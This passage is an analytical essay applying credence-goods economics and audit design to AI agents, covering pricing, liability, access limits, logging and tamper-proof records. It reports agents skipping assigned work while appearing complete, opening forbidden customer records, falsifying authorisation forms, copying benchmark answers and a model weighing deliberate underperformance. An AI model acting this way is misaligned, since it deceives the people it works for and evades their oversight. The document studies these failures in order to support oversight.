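Taxi rides offer a clear example of overtreatment. The passenger pays on arrival, which works like liability, and the meter works like verifiability, but the driver can still take a detour. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a fixed charge per ride makes detours less rewarding, since the driver does better by picking up the next passenger. An agent billed at a constant markup per token has no fixed charge, and the provider earns more from a longer run. The provider also often decides how much the model will reason and then sells that reasoning, much like a doctor who both prescribes and sells drugs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe separating doctors from pharmacies as a way to avoid this. An agent's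 meter is also less reliable than a taxi's, because the seller counts the tokens out of the customer's sight.

A provider that runs a cheaper model than the customer ordered can commit either of two frauds. If the cheaper model fails at the task, the customer suffers undertreatment. If it succeeds and the provider bills for the better model, the customer is overcharged. Liability for results addresses undertreatment but not overcharging.

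Providers might also settle on low quality without lying about it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models two firms that can each sell a better or a worse AI model. The better one makes fewer errors but costs more and runs more slowly. A firm can buy honest certification of its quality, but only some users understand the certificate. Both firms may then sell the worse model, sometimes even when society would be better off if one sold the better model. Liability and verifiability were interchangeable in the standard example, but the remedies here have different effects. Standardised certificates increase the number of users who can reward quality, minimum standards work directly but bluntly, and liability changes what it costs a firm to sell a poor model.

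The analogy fails for the agent that opened 12 contracts and guessed the other 38 correctly. By the model's definitions, it solved the buyer's problem. The firm's problem turned out to be small, since every supplier had signed the standard terms, so the cheap treatment was sufficient. An economist using the model would call this efficient service, with some overcharging if the firm paid for 50 readings. The firm would disagree, because it wanted the contracts read so that it could rely on the rows it did not check.

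What the agent did when it looked at the customer records fits none of the three frauds. In the model, a buyer's gain is the value of the solution minus the price, and opening those records changed neither. Liability cannot deter such a breach. Suppose breaking a rule is worth *s* to the provider, the breach leads to a penalty *F* with probability *q*, and the provider cares only about money. The provider will keep to the rule only if *q* × *F* is at least *s*. If only bad results are penalised, a breach that leaves the result unchanged does not make a penalty more likely, so *q* is zero and no penalty is large enough. Verifiability in the model's sense does not help either, because it lets the buyer check only which of two treatments the seller gave, not what else happened along the way.

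### Potemkin attributes

Food economists faced this problem with organic farming and animal welfare, where buyers pay extra for a process that leaves the food looking and tasting the same. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003) call such qualities Potemkin attributes in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (On the Credibility of Certification Systems). The name refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Jahn et al. credit the idea to Tietzel and Weber (1991) and to earlier work by Spiller.

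They use "credence attribute" more narrowly than most economists do, to mean something that a buyer cannot detect in the finished product but an outside expert can. For example, a laboratory can find pesticide residue. A Potemkin attribute is one that neither the buyer nor any outside body can detect in the finished product. A laboratory test of the product will not show whether a farmer kept the animals well, for instance.

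This difference affects what a seller can credibly promise. A company that spends heavily on advertising its residue-free apples could lose that investment if a consumer group tests them, so buyers have some reason to believe it. A company that advertises happy pigs runs no such risk, since no test of the pork could expose a false claim. Dishonest sellers can make the same claim at lower cost and may drive out honest ones. Jahn and colleagues conclude that no single seller can make such claims believable on its own. Independent inspectors have to follow production as it happens, along the whole supply chain, with regular visits and additional random checks. American organic certification is likewise based on how farmers produce the food, and Deaton et al. point out in *A Note on the Economy of Qualities* that it does not require regular testing of the product itself.

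In these terms, the guessed contracts are partly like pesticide residue, because rereading the contracts or planting an odd clause can expose the guessing. The visit to the customer records and the padding of the bill are Potemkin attributes. The advice to follow the whole chain also applies here, because an inspector who looks only at the model provider will miss what happens at any outside service the agent uses.

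Shoppers who rely on inspection must trust the inspectors, because they cannot judge how well the inspectors did their work. Jahn and colleagues therefore call the label itself a Potemkin good. They cite Germany's nitrofen scandal, in which organic grain became heavily contaminated in a warehouse polluted with pesticide and the certifier did not notice. A laboratory can detect contamination, so inspecting production is no reason to stop testing the product where a test would work.

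### A dishonest provider and a disobedient agent

The standard theory is about sellers who know what the buyer needs and choose to cheat. Sutter (2023) says the seller's better information creates incentives to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that every diagnosis is correct and set aside sellers who differ in skill or put too little effort into the diagnosis. Their model also leaves out accidental errors, such as a mechanic forgetting a step.

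An honest AI provider may still sell runs that break the rules. It may have told the agent to stay out of the customer records, charged a fair price and not known that the agent looked at them. Equal margins would not have prevented this, because they remove the provider's motive to cheat. This provider had no such motive, and the agent does not receive the margin. The benchmark results also don't look much like cost-cutting, since successful runs in the patient-advocacy cases were longer on average when they broke a rule.

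Incentives still matter indirectly, because the provider or deployer decides how much to spend on the agent. For example, cutting Muse Spark's reasoning lowered its success rate only modestly but made hidden violations far more common. A company could make that cut in good faith, and outcome liability would make it pay for the extra failures but not for the hidden violations.

In Erlei's study, a human seller can delegate to a language model and choose its objective. This adds a remedy that the 2006 model lacks. Suppose buyers can see that the seller's AI is set to maximise the total gain of buyer and seller. It will not undertreat a big problem, because proper treatment yields 10 − 6 = 4 in total, while the cheap treatment yields −2. It will not overtreat a small problem, because that would reduce the total from 8 to 4. It may still overcharge, since that only moves money from buyer to seller.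 Erlei therefore predicts the same outcome as under liability, with a price of 5 and a joint gain of 6, even when no rule binds the seller.

That prediction holds only if the AI pursues the objective it was given, and an agent that takes shortcuts unasked does not do so reliably. The objective also leaves out anyone who is not party to the sale, so an agent that faithfully maximised the gain of the firm and the provider would open the customer records whenever it expected them to improve the table.

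If the provider is honest, an ordinary log will show that the agent opened the customer records, and the provider can correct the instructions or block access to that folder. But a dishonest provider can delete the entry before anyone asks for the log, so a customer who suspects fraud needs a record that the provider could not have altered.

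## The case for liability, pricing and restricted access

Someone still has to read such a record, and reading it carefully may take longer than the agent took to do the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats this need for human checking as the main limit on what an economy full of agents can achieve. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the work depends on human time. As the gap widens, firms find it profitable to deploy agents whose work nobody has checked, and other people bear part of the risk. A second AI could check the work, but it may share the first one's blind spots.

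Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move to companies that can insure or guarantee what an agent produces. They also want more spending on monitoring, so they don't regard liability as a full substitute for inspection. But their diagnosis suggests that customers could inspect less if providers had little to gain from cheating or no means of doing it. A customer can make the provider pay for bad results, choose a form of payment that doesn't reward padding, switch providers, or block the agent from folders it doesn't need.

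### Liability in the laboratory

In theory, liability and verifiability work equally well. Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 students, using the payoffs from the standard example. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds, in 16 versions of the market that varied liability, verifiability, competition and whether buyers could recognise a seller they had met before. These are the results without competition or recognisable sellers:

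| Rule in force | Buyers who traded | Share of the possible gain achieved | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Buyer's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

A buyer who always stayed out would have earned 1.6, so without liability the average buyer would have done better to stay at home.

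Verifiability failed partly because it needs equal margins on the two treatments, and sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which looks like a fair split but earns the seller 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Even sellers with equal margins gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers who didn't need it. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that some sellers dislike earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 either way, while a buyer with a small problem keeps 6 after the cheap treatment and 2 after the expensive one. An envious seller can therefore give the expensive treatment to bring the buyer's earnings down to his own without losing any money. The team concludes that asking the mechanic for the old parts is not an effective remedy, and notes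 that two of its members had earlier recommended it.

Under liability, sellers still overcharged 75% of the time when they could, down from 88%, and the average price paid rose from 7.08 to 7.77. Verifiability worked better when sellers competed and buyers could recognise them. It then raised the share of the possible gain from 14% to 46%, though liability raised it to 96%.

Liability was perfect in this experiment because the software did not offer the cheap treatment to a seller whose customer had a big problem. Liability is harder for courts to enforce. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court cannot easily measure whether a patient is still in pain, and that the outcome may depend on what the customer did. If the firm in the contract example misses a renewal deadline, the agent may have misread the contract, or an employee may have forgotten to check the table.

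### Language models as sellers and buyers

Erlei repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing all eight parts in a single round. No AI buyer approached a seller without liability, with or without verifiability, but every buyer did when there was liability. The AI sellers had set their prices too high, and the AI buyers expected them to cheat. The buyers' expectation was correct, because sellers told to maximise their own income cheated whenever the rules allowed it, and sellers given no objective cheated much of the time.

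Human buyers were more trusting, but they trusted AI sellers less than human ones. With no rules in force, 66% of them approached a human seller, while 44% to 50% approached an AI seller acting for a human owner. Four human sellers together earned 3.2, and their four buyers earned 7.4. Four AI sellers earned between 5.2 and 10.0, depending on which earlier market data the model had seen, and their buyers' income ranged from 3.6 down to a loss of 0.8. Liability removed the difference in total gains between markets with human sellers and those with AI sellers, but not always the difference in how sellers and buyers shared those gains. In two of the three versions, AI sellers under liability still earned more than twice as much as human ones. A company therefore has a reason to put such a model in charge of sales even where doing so lowers the market's total gains.

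When Erlei let human sellers choose the model's objective and set no other rule, disclosing the choice to buyers raised the market's income from 52% to 74% of what was possible. The share of buyers who picked a selfish AI seller fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one set to maximise the joint gain rose from 20% to 58%. But sellers earned most when all the models were selfish and buyers couldn't see it, so many would probably not disclose their choice unless a rule required it. Buyers could also trust the disclosure because the experimenter had set the objective. A real provider would have to prove which instructions its model had received, and those instructions are also a hidden part of the process.

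Repeated trading does not seem to stop AI sellers from cheating. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran markets of GPT-5.1 agents for 16 rounds without liability. Prices fell quickly, and by the fourth round nearly every buyer was trading, even with selfish sellers. But those sellers kept giving the cheap treatment to nearly everyone with a big problem. Buyers paid attention to how low prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. On average, markets with selfish sellers achieved about 31% of the possible gain, compared with 83% when sellers were told to care only about fairness and 88% when they were told to maximise the joint gain. The sellers maximising joint gain lost money when they were free to charge either price, which no real firm could keep doing.

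Both models are now old, and newer ones may set prices more sensibly. The result on liability is better supported, since it appeared with students, with online participants and in one-round markets with both models.

### Paying by token, by task or by result

Taxi fares show what happens when a seller earns more by doing more. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men on 174 taxi rides around Athens in 2010 with hidden GPS recorders. The men left the same taxi stand for the same destination a minute or two apart. One gave only the address, in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. The Greek tariff had a small fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre, or per minute in slow traffic. The team calculated that a minute on a detour earned the driver €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16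 for a minute in a traffic jam.

Detours made up 8% of the distance on average, and they were twice as long for passengers who said they did not know the city. Drivers overcharged English speakers on 19% of rides and Greek speakers, who presumably knew the tariff, on 7%. The published version, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), estimates that not knowing the tariff made a passenger about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. The drivers seem to have chosen the fraud that each passenger was least able to notice.

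Who pays also matters. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter use "second-degree moral hazard" to describe sellers doing more, or charging more, because they expect the customer not to mind the cost. An employee who runs an agent on the company's account is such a customer.

To compare ways of paying for the contract review, suppose the provider spends $6 per million tokens. The honest run uses 500,000 tokens, the padded run uses 800,000, and the run that opens only 12 contracts uses 120,000. The prices and token counts are invented. The table shows the provider's profit.

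| Form of payment | Honest run | Needless reasoning | Tokens no model wrote | 38 contracts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per million tokens | $2.00 | $3.20 | $5.00 | $0.48 |
| Flat fee of $5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 | $4.28 |
| $5 if five random rows are right | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 | $3.93 on average |
| $2 plus $6 per million tokens | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Payment by token encourages overtreatment and, above all, overcharging. A provider paid this way has no reason to skip contracts unless it also bills for the 380,000 tokens it saved, which earns it $4.28. A flat fee removes the incentive for padding but makes skipping very profitable. It also rewards a provider for switching to a cheaper model.

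Payment by result should fix this only to the extent that the customer checks the result. With a spot check of five rows, the provider loses its fee about 7% of the time and still earns far more by skipping. Rereading all 50 contracts would cut the average profit from skipping to $1.60, less than honest work earns, but would defeat the purpose of hiring the agent. Payment by result can also make some breaches more attractive. An agent that looks in the customer records for a supplier's full legal name may improve its chance of passing the check, and none of these schemes charges it for looking.

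In the last row, the customer pays for tokens at cost plus a fixed profit, which applies the theory's equal margins. Length no longer affects the provider's profit, but the provider can still earn more by inventing tokens. The customer would also need to know the provider's costs. The experiments give another reason for caution. Erlei found that a model that had seen data from human markets posted equal margins, which removed its motive to cheat, but still gave every buyer the cheap treatment.

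### Reputation

A provider that hopes to sell the firm another review next quarter risks losing that sale if the firm finds a mistake. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a company that buys answers from an AI model, may verify them at its own expense, and resells them. The customer cannot see how much effort the company puts into verification, but leaves for good after noticing a wrong answer. If there is no future business to lose, the company does not verify. Otherwise, it weighs the cost of verifying today against the higher risk of losing the customer if it doesn't.

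For the company to keep verifying, its profit on each sale has to be at least

*c* × [1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)] / [*δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)],

where *c* is the cost of verifying, *h*₀ and *h* are the error rates without and with it, and *δ* is the weight the company gives to the next period's profit. With figures from the paper's numerical example, the model errs 20% of the time, and one unit of effort costs 0.125 and cuts errors to about 10%. If *δ* is 0.95, the company needs a profit of about 0.19 per sale. It has to charge about 0.36, though the model's fee and the verification together cost only 0.175. A customer who beats the price down to cost also removes the company's reason to be careful. Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that verification increases with the share of customers for whom errors are expensive, as in law or medicine.

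All this depends on the customer noticing failures. The denominator contains *h*₀ − *h*, the amount by which effort reduces visible failures. If the effort goes into keeping the agent out of the customer records, visible failures don't fall, so the denominator is zero and no profit is large enough to sustain the effort.

Experiments with people have also found that reputation can fail to improve service. When Dulleck and colleagues let buyers recognise sellers in the market without rules or competition, trade rose from 45% to 63%, but undertreatment did not fall and buyers earned no more. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from reputation. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the results differed because buyers in those earlier experiments always discovered cheating. Balafoutas and colleagues describe a field experiment on car repairs in which Schneider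 also found that concern for reputation did not affect the service.

In the markets without verifiability that Erlei and Meub ran, making AI sellers recognisable cut buyers' combined income from $160 to $55 when the sellers were selfish, but raised it from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated objective. Buyers in these markets and in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues could draw only on their own experience. Public reviews might help more, although Huck, Lünser and Tyran found no added benefit from showing buyers how sellers had treated other buyers. Reviewers also can't report problems they didn't notice.

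### Taking away the means

An agent can't open a folder it has no permission to access. Security engineers use the term least privilege for giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on how to apply this principle to agents. They argue that software should allow or refuse each tool call as the agent makes it, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. The decision should depend on whose authority the agent is using, for which task, and on what data. When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first had.

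In the contract example, the firm could issue a credential that opens one folder, permits only reading, and expires after two hours. It could also withhold tools the job does not need, such as email, web browsing, or the ability to delegate the reading to another agent. The firm would then no longer have to search the log for visits to the customer records, changes to the contracts, or emails to outsiders. Nobody could use a leaked copy of the credential after it expired. The firm would still have to test that the restrictions work, but only when it set them up or changed them, rather than after every run.

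A restriction holds even against a dishonest provider if the firm's own drive blocks the request, but the firm has to trust the provider again if it relies on the provider's harness to do so. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that the servers connecting agents to tools often have broad access to the machines they run on, so a rule written for the agent may not limit the software that acts for it.

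Locks are better at preventing forbidden acts than at making an agent do its work properly. Software can block a refund until the agent has called the identity check, and it could reject the table until the agent has opened all 50 files, but it can't make the agent read them carefully. A lock that opens when a condition is met also depends on reliable evidence that the condition has been met. In the patient-advocacy tests, agents falsified a patient's authorisation on a form, and a lock that relied on the form would have allowed them to proceed.

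A more basic limit is that permissions cannot stop an agent from reading data its task requires. The agent has to read the contracts, so it will see the prices in them, and restricting access to the drive does not limit what the provider does with the text once it arrives. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems, alongside enforcement while the agent is running. For example, a support agent that may look up any customer who calls could assemble the whole customer list through lookups that are each allowed. A cap on lookups would help, but it would have to be high for a busy agent.

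Restricting access can also leave work incomplete. The agent that went looking for a supplier's legal name may have had a good reason, and a locked folder would have left a gap in the table. The firm could provide a tool that returns only the legal name from the record, but someone has to foresee the need and build it. That is practical for a review the firm repeats every quarter, but less practical for a one-time task.

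### Penalties, warranties and insurance

When restricting access can't prevent a breach and the result doesn't show it, the firm can make the provider liable for the breach itself. The contract would set a penalty for opening the customer records, even if the table was right. Someone still has to detect the breach, which brings back some of the cost of inspection, but supporters of liability can reply that a large penalty makes up for rare inspection. In the contract review with five spot checks, a penalty of about $28 on top of the lost fee would make skipping unprofitable. If opening the customer records is worth $2 to the provider and the firm would discover it in one run out of 200, the penalty has to be $400.

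That reasoning works when the penalty is a modest multiple of the gain. When detection is very rare, the necessary penalty may exceed what the provider owns, and a larger fine won't deter a company that a smaller one would already bankrupt. Large penalties also make mistakes expensive, and few honest providers would accept fines of 200 times the gain based on a judge model as fallible as the one in *CXBench*.

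A provider could turn the penalty into a selling point by offering a warranty that covers losses from any wrong row for five years, including errors that surface only when a contract comes up for renewal. Careful providers could offer this more cheaply than careless ones, so the offer would give customers some evidence that a provider is careful. A warranty against opening the customer records could work in the same way, but only if someone other than the provider can establish that a breach happened. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could make the promise at no cost.

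Insurance covers damages that a provider could not afford to pay. The insurer also has its own money at stake, and it can refuse to cover providers that hand out broad credentials, or charge them more. But people who don't know that an agent has read their records won't file claims. A provider with few claims would therefore look safe even if its agents were breaking the rules without being caught. To price the risk properly, the insurer would need logs, and people to examine them, to find out how often breaches happen.

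## The case for records and outside auditors

An insurer of AI agents could get better records than an insurer of factories. A factory inspector sees a few days of work and has to infer the rest from paperwork and interviews. An agent acts by writing requests, and the harness has to handle every one, so it can store them all cheaply. Because of this difference, supporters of record-keeping want companies to keep a record of every run and let people independent of the provider read it. Penalties, warranties and locks would still be useful, but a court or insurer would check the record to see whether the agent broke a rule.

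### What logs have revealed

Someone who relies on a benchmark score assumes that it reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will be safe to use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail mark cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

Their examples include scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Agents that were supposed to answer questions by researching the web found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Another agent, asked to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper, read text files instead of running the scripts. On a cybersecurity test where scores were too low, researchers at Transluce, which makes software for reading logs, raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In a test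 of its abilities, OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose but then answered honestly, so the problem was visible only in its reasoning text.

The team also read logs from 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The rubric for the automated part of the search covered only failed runs, so the search was more likely to find tasks where agents were unfairly failed than tasks where they were unfairly passed. Still, an honest provider could use logs like these to defend itself against a wrong grade.

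In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Two old models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline that compared only their overall scores would have missed this difference.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win", however the agent achieved it. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the task changed slightly. The same reasoning applies to the firm with 50 contracts, which may rent the same agent next quarter.

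### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues argue that a record must meet five conditions before an auditor can defend a verdict.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | In the contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Which files it opened, by name |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, refusals and approvals | Whether the drive refused a request before the agent found another way in |
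| Policy checkability | Whether the agent complied with a stated rule | Whether any file lay outside the permitted folder |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | Whether the agent, a second agent or an employee asked for the customer records |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone changed the record | Whether an entry disappeared before the audit |

Companies often fail to log every stage of an agent's work. Suppose a log shows that an agent looked up customer records and then sent an email, but omits that a policy check blocked the first version and a person approved the second. An auditor then cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or rewrote the message to get around the check.

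The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Nian and colleagues leave open how to check compliance with a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because that depends on what the text means.

To show that such records are practical, the team cites Aegis, its own software for intercepting tool calls before they run. Aegis checks each call against the policy and writes a signed record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A company that restricts an agent's access in this way therefore gets a record with almost no extra burden. But all the evidence comes from the team's own tools, and the team has not fully audited a deployed system. Aegis is also more reliable at recording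 which agent made a call than who gave the agent its task.

Auditability has wide support in principle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people contributed to the Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues define auditability to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the run and afterwards. They say developers should build logs that include the plans an agent rejected, and deployers should protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, they hold whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

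### What the record holds, and for whom

Together, these proposals imply that a usable record of the contract review would contain:

- the firm's instruction, word for word, and any instructions that the provider or deployer added;
- the agent's permissions, and the version of the policy that granted them;
- the versions of the model and the harness;
- every tool call, with its details, its time and what came back, including errors and refusals;
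- the data the agent touched, by file name or record number;
- every approval, with the name of the person who gave it;
- any work the agent passed to another agent.

The policy version matters because the firm may change its rules between the run and the audit. An auditor who applied the new rules to an old run could find a violation where there was none.

Few people should see all of this evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) distinguishes the people who need evidence by what they need to do with it.

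| Reader | What they need to see |
|---|---|
| User | The actions that had consequences, and what can still be changed |
| Operator | Current warnings, and cases waiting for a person |
| Developer | The detailed run, including errors and the state of the systems |
| Auditor | Where the evidence came from, policy versions, permissions and stored decisions |
| Affected person | The action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction |

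An action should have the same identifier in every view. A customer whose record the agent opened could then point an auditor to the exact entry without seeing the contracts.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, independent checks of the work in only four, and a way to challenge an action in one. Companies may have controls they do not publish, and the sample favoured detailed documents. Shi and DiFranzo also argue that a log is only evidence. To hold a company to account, someone must be able to question it and demand a remedy.

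### One task across several companies

A dispute may involve records from several companies. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted a login token that the person may have approved weeks earlier, and it never saw the instructions for this task.

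Luitel proposes a task reference, an identifier that is unique to one job, is sent with every request and appears in every company's record. The reference alone gives the agent no authority. The provider turns the user's instruction into limits that other systems can check, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. The user approves these limits, and the provider signs a record tying them to the user's account, the agent and the reference. If the agent tries to buy something, the retailer reads the signed record at checkout and refuses the sale.

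In the contract review, the firm's drive would store the reference beside each file the agent opened. If the agent opened the customer records, the firm would then have evidence of this from a source other than the provider. But an identifier that links records also makes it easier to track people, so Luitel wants it to expire quickly and to be visible only to the companies involved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces some of these records for purchases, but it does not settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

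### What the law requires

Most of these duties are not yet law. But according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

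Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

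The logging rule also leaves open much of what the logs must contain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its sale and overseeing its operation. It sets minimum contents, such as the database searched and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. Technical standards could fill the gap, but most are unfinished, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not be enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

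The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office powers over most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order access to a system, require a company to keep data, inspect its premises, and appoint independent auditors. These powers are for enforcing the AI Act, so the Office could not use them merely because an agent broke a private contract.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper in February 2026 on how agents can prove their identity and authority. Luitel reports that the first phase would cover agents working inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources, such as the shopping agent. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced on 21 July, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct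 NIST to identify or develop standards for such records, but would not expressly require companies to link the records.

The European rules could cover skipped steps and the use of forbidden data in a high-risk system, provided those events count as relevant for logging. They do not mention token counts, and none of their three stated purposes concerns inflated bills. An ordinary review of supplier contracts would probably not be high-risk. Data-protection law would still govern the customer records, but the firm would have to obtain the log through its contract with the provider.

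### How many runs an auditor has to read

Once the logs exist, an auditor can read a random sample. If a share *p* of runs contains a violation, the chance that *n* sampled runs include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With violations in 2% of runs, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including one. The auditor will find it only if the log shows it and the auditor notices it. An auditor who misses half the violations needs to read about twice as many runs for the same chance of finding one.

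| Share of runs with a violation | Runs to read if the reader catches every violation | If the reader catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, as in the successful patient-advocacy runs | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of runs, so 149 logs work as well for a million runs as for ten thousand. If all 149 are clean, they support the claim that violations occur in fewer than about 2% of runs, but not that the agent always obeys. There could still be nearly 2,000 violations in 100,000 runs.

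Sampling can also deter cheating. The chance of a penalty is the share of runs audited times the share of breaches that the auditor catches in them, so cheating does not pay if

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from cheating.

Opening the customer records is worth $2 to the provider. The earlier penalty of $400 for this breach applies when an auditor reads 1% of runs and catches half the breaches in them. If the auditor reads 5% and catches 80%, the penalty falls to $50. The provider must not know in advance which runs the auditor will choose.

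Stored logs allow much smaller penalties, because an auditor who finds one breach can search the rest. Suppose the agent opens the customer records in 2% of 100,000 runs, and the auditor samples 149. If the provider pays only for breaches in the sample, the penalty for each has to exceed about $1,340. If finding one breach leads the auditor to search every log, and the provider pays for every breach, about $2.10 each is enough, because the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The advantage shrinks when breaches are rare. At one in 10,000 runs, the sample has only a 1.5% chance of containing one, and the penalty for each breach has to be about $135.

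### Privacy, secrets, volume and mistaken reviewers

A log meant to help protect sensitive data can also expose it. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs may hold sensitive inputs and become targets for attackers. Companies can reduce this risk by recording less. For example, an auditor checking the rule about customer records needs the names of the files the agent opened, but not their contents. Companies can also redact logs or restrict who reads them. But redaction can remove a field the auditor needs, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy techniques leave a record good enough for an audit.

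Providers may also object that logs reveal trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators restricted access to the logs instead of publishing them. Tool calls would be enough to check most rules in the contract review, and they reveal less about a provider's methods than the reasoning text does. But an auditor without the reasoning text would have missed o3's reasoning about failing on purpose.

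A person would need about 25 hours to read one log if it is as long as the honest contract run, at 500,000 tokens or roughly 375,000 words. A sample of 149 such logs would take about 3,700 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. A language model could read the same sample for about $745 at the example's price of $10 per million tokens. An ordinary program could search the logs for violations of a simple rule, such as staying inside one folder, for almost nothing.

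Models make mistakes as reviewers, though. When Kirgis and colleagues tested them on finding faulty airline tasks, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If 2% of 10,000 runs contained violations, a reviewer with Sonnet's error rates would catch 192 of those 200 runs but also flag 3,528 runs without violations, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right.

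That comparison is probably too harsh for most audits. Deciding whether a task is ambiguous takes judgment, and a separate team that checked the same 50 tasks agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on only 41. Kirgis and colleagues recommend narrowing a broad question into a list of definite conditions, then comparing the model's answers with human ones on logs that nobody used to write the list. For rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, they would accept more false alarms to avoid missing one, since people can check each alarm against the log. That check is reliable only if nobody has altered the log since the run.

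## The case for technical proof

Even a diligent, independent auditor can clear a provider that broke the rules if the log has been altered. Supporters of technical proof therefore care most about where the evidence comes from. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, complains that with today's logging tools, the software that misbehaves writes its own log, and the company running it can alter that log before anyone else sees it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to provider-signed records because the provider is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

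Proponents of technical proof want evidence that a dishonest provider could not have made up on its own. It can come from mathematics, hardware, or an outside service that took part in the run. The overhead ranges from microseconds per action to many times what the work itself requires.

### Hash-chained logs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on the whole log up to that point.

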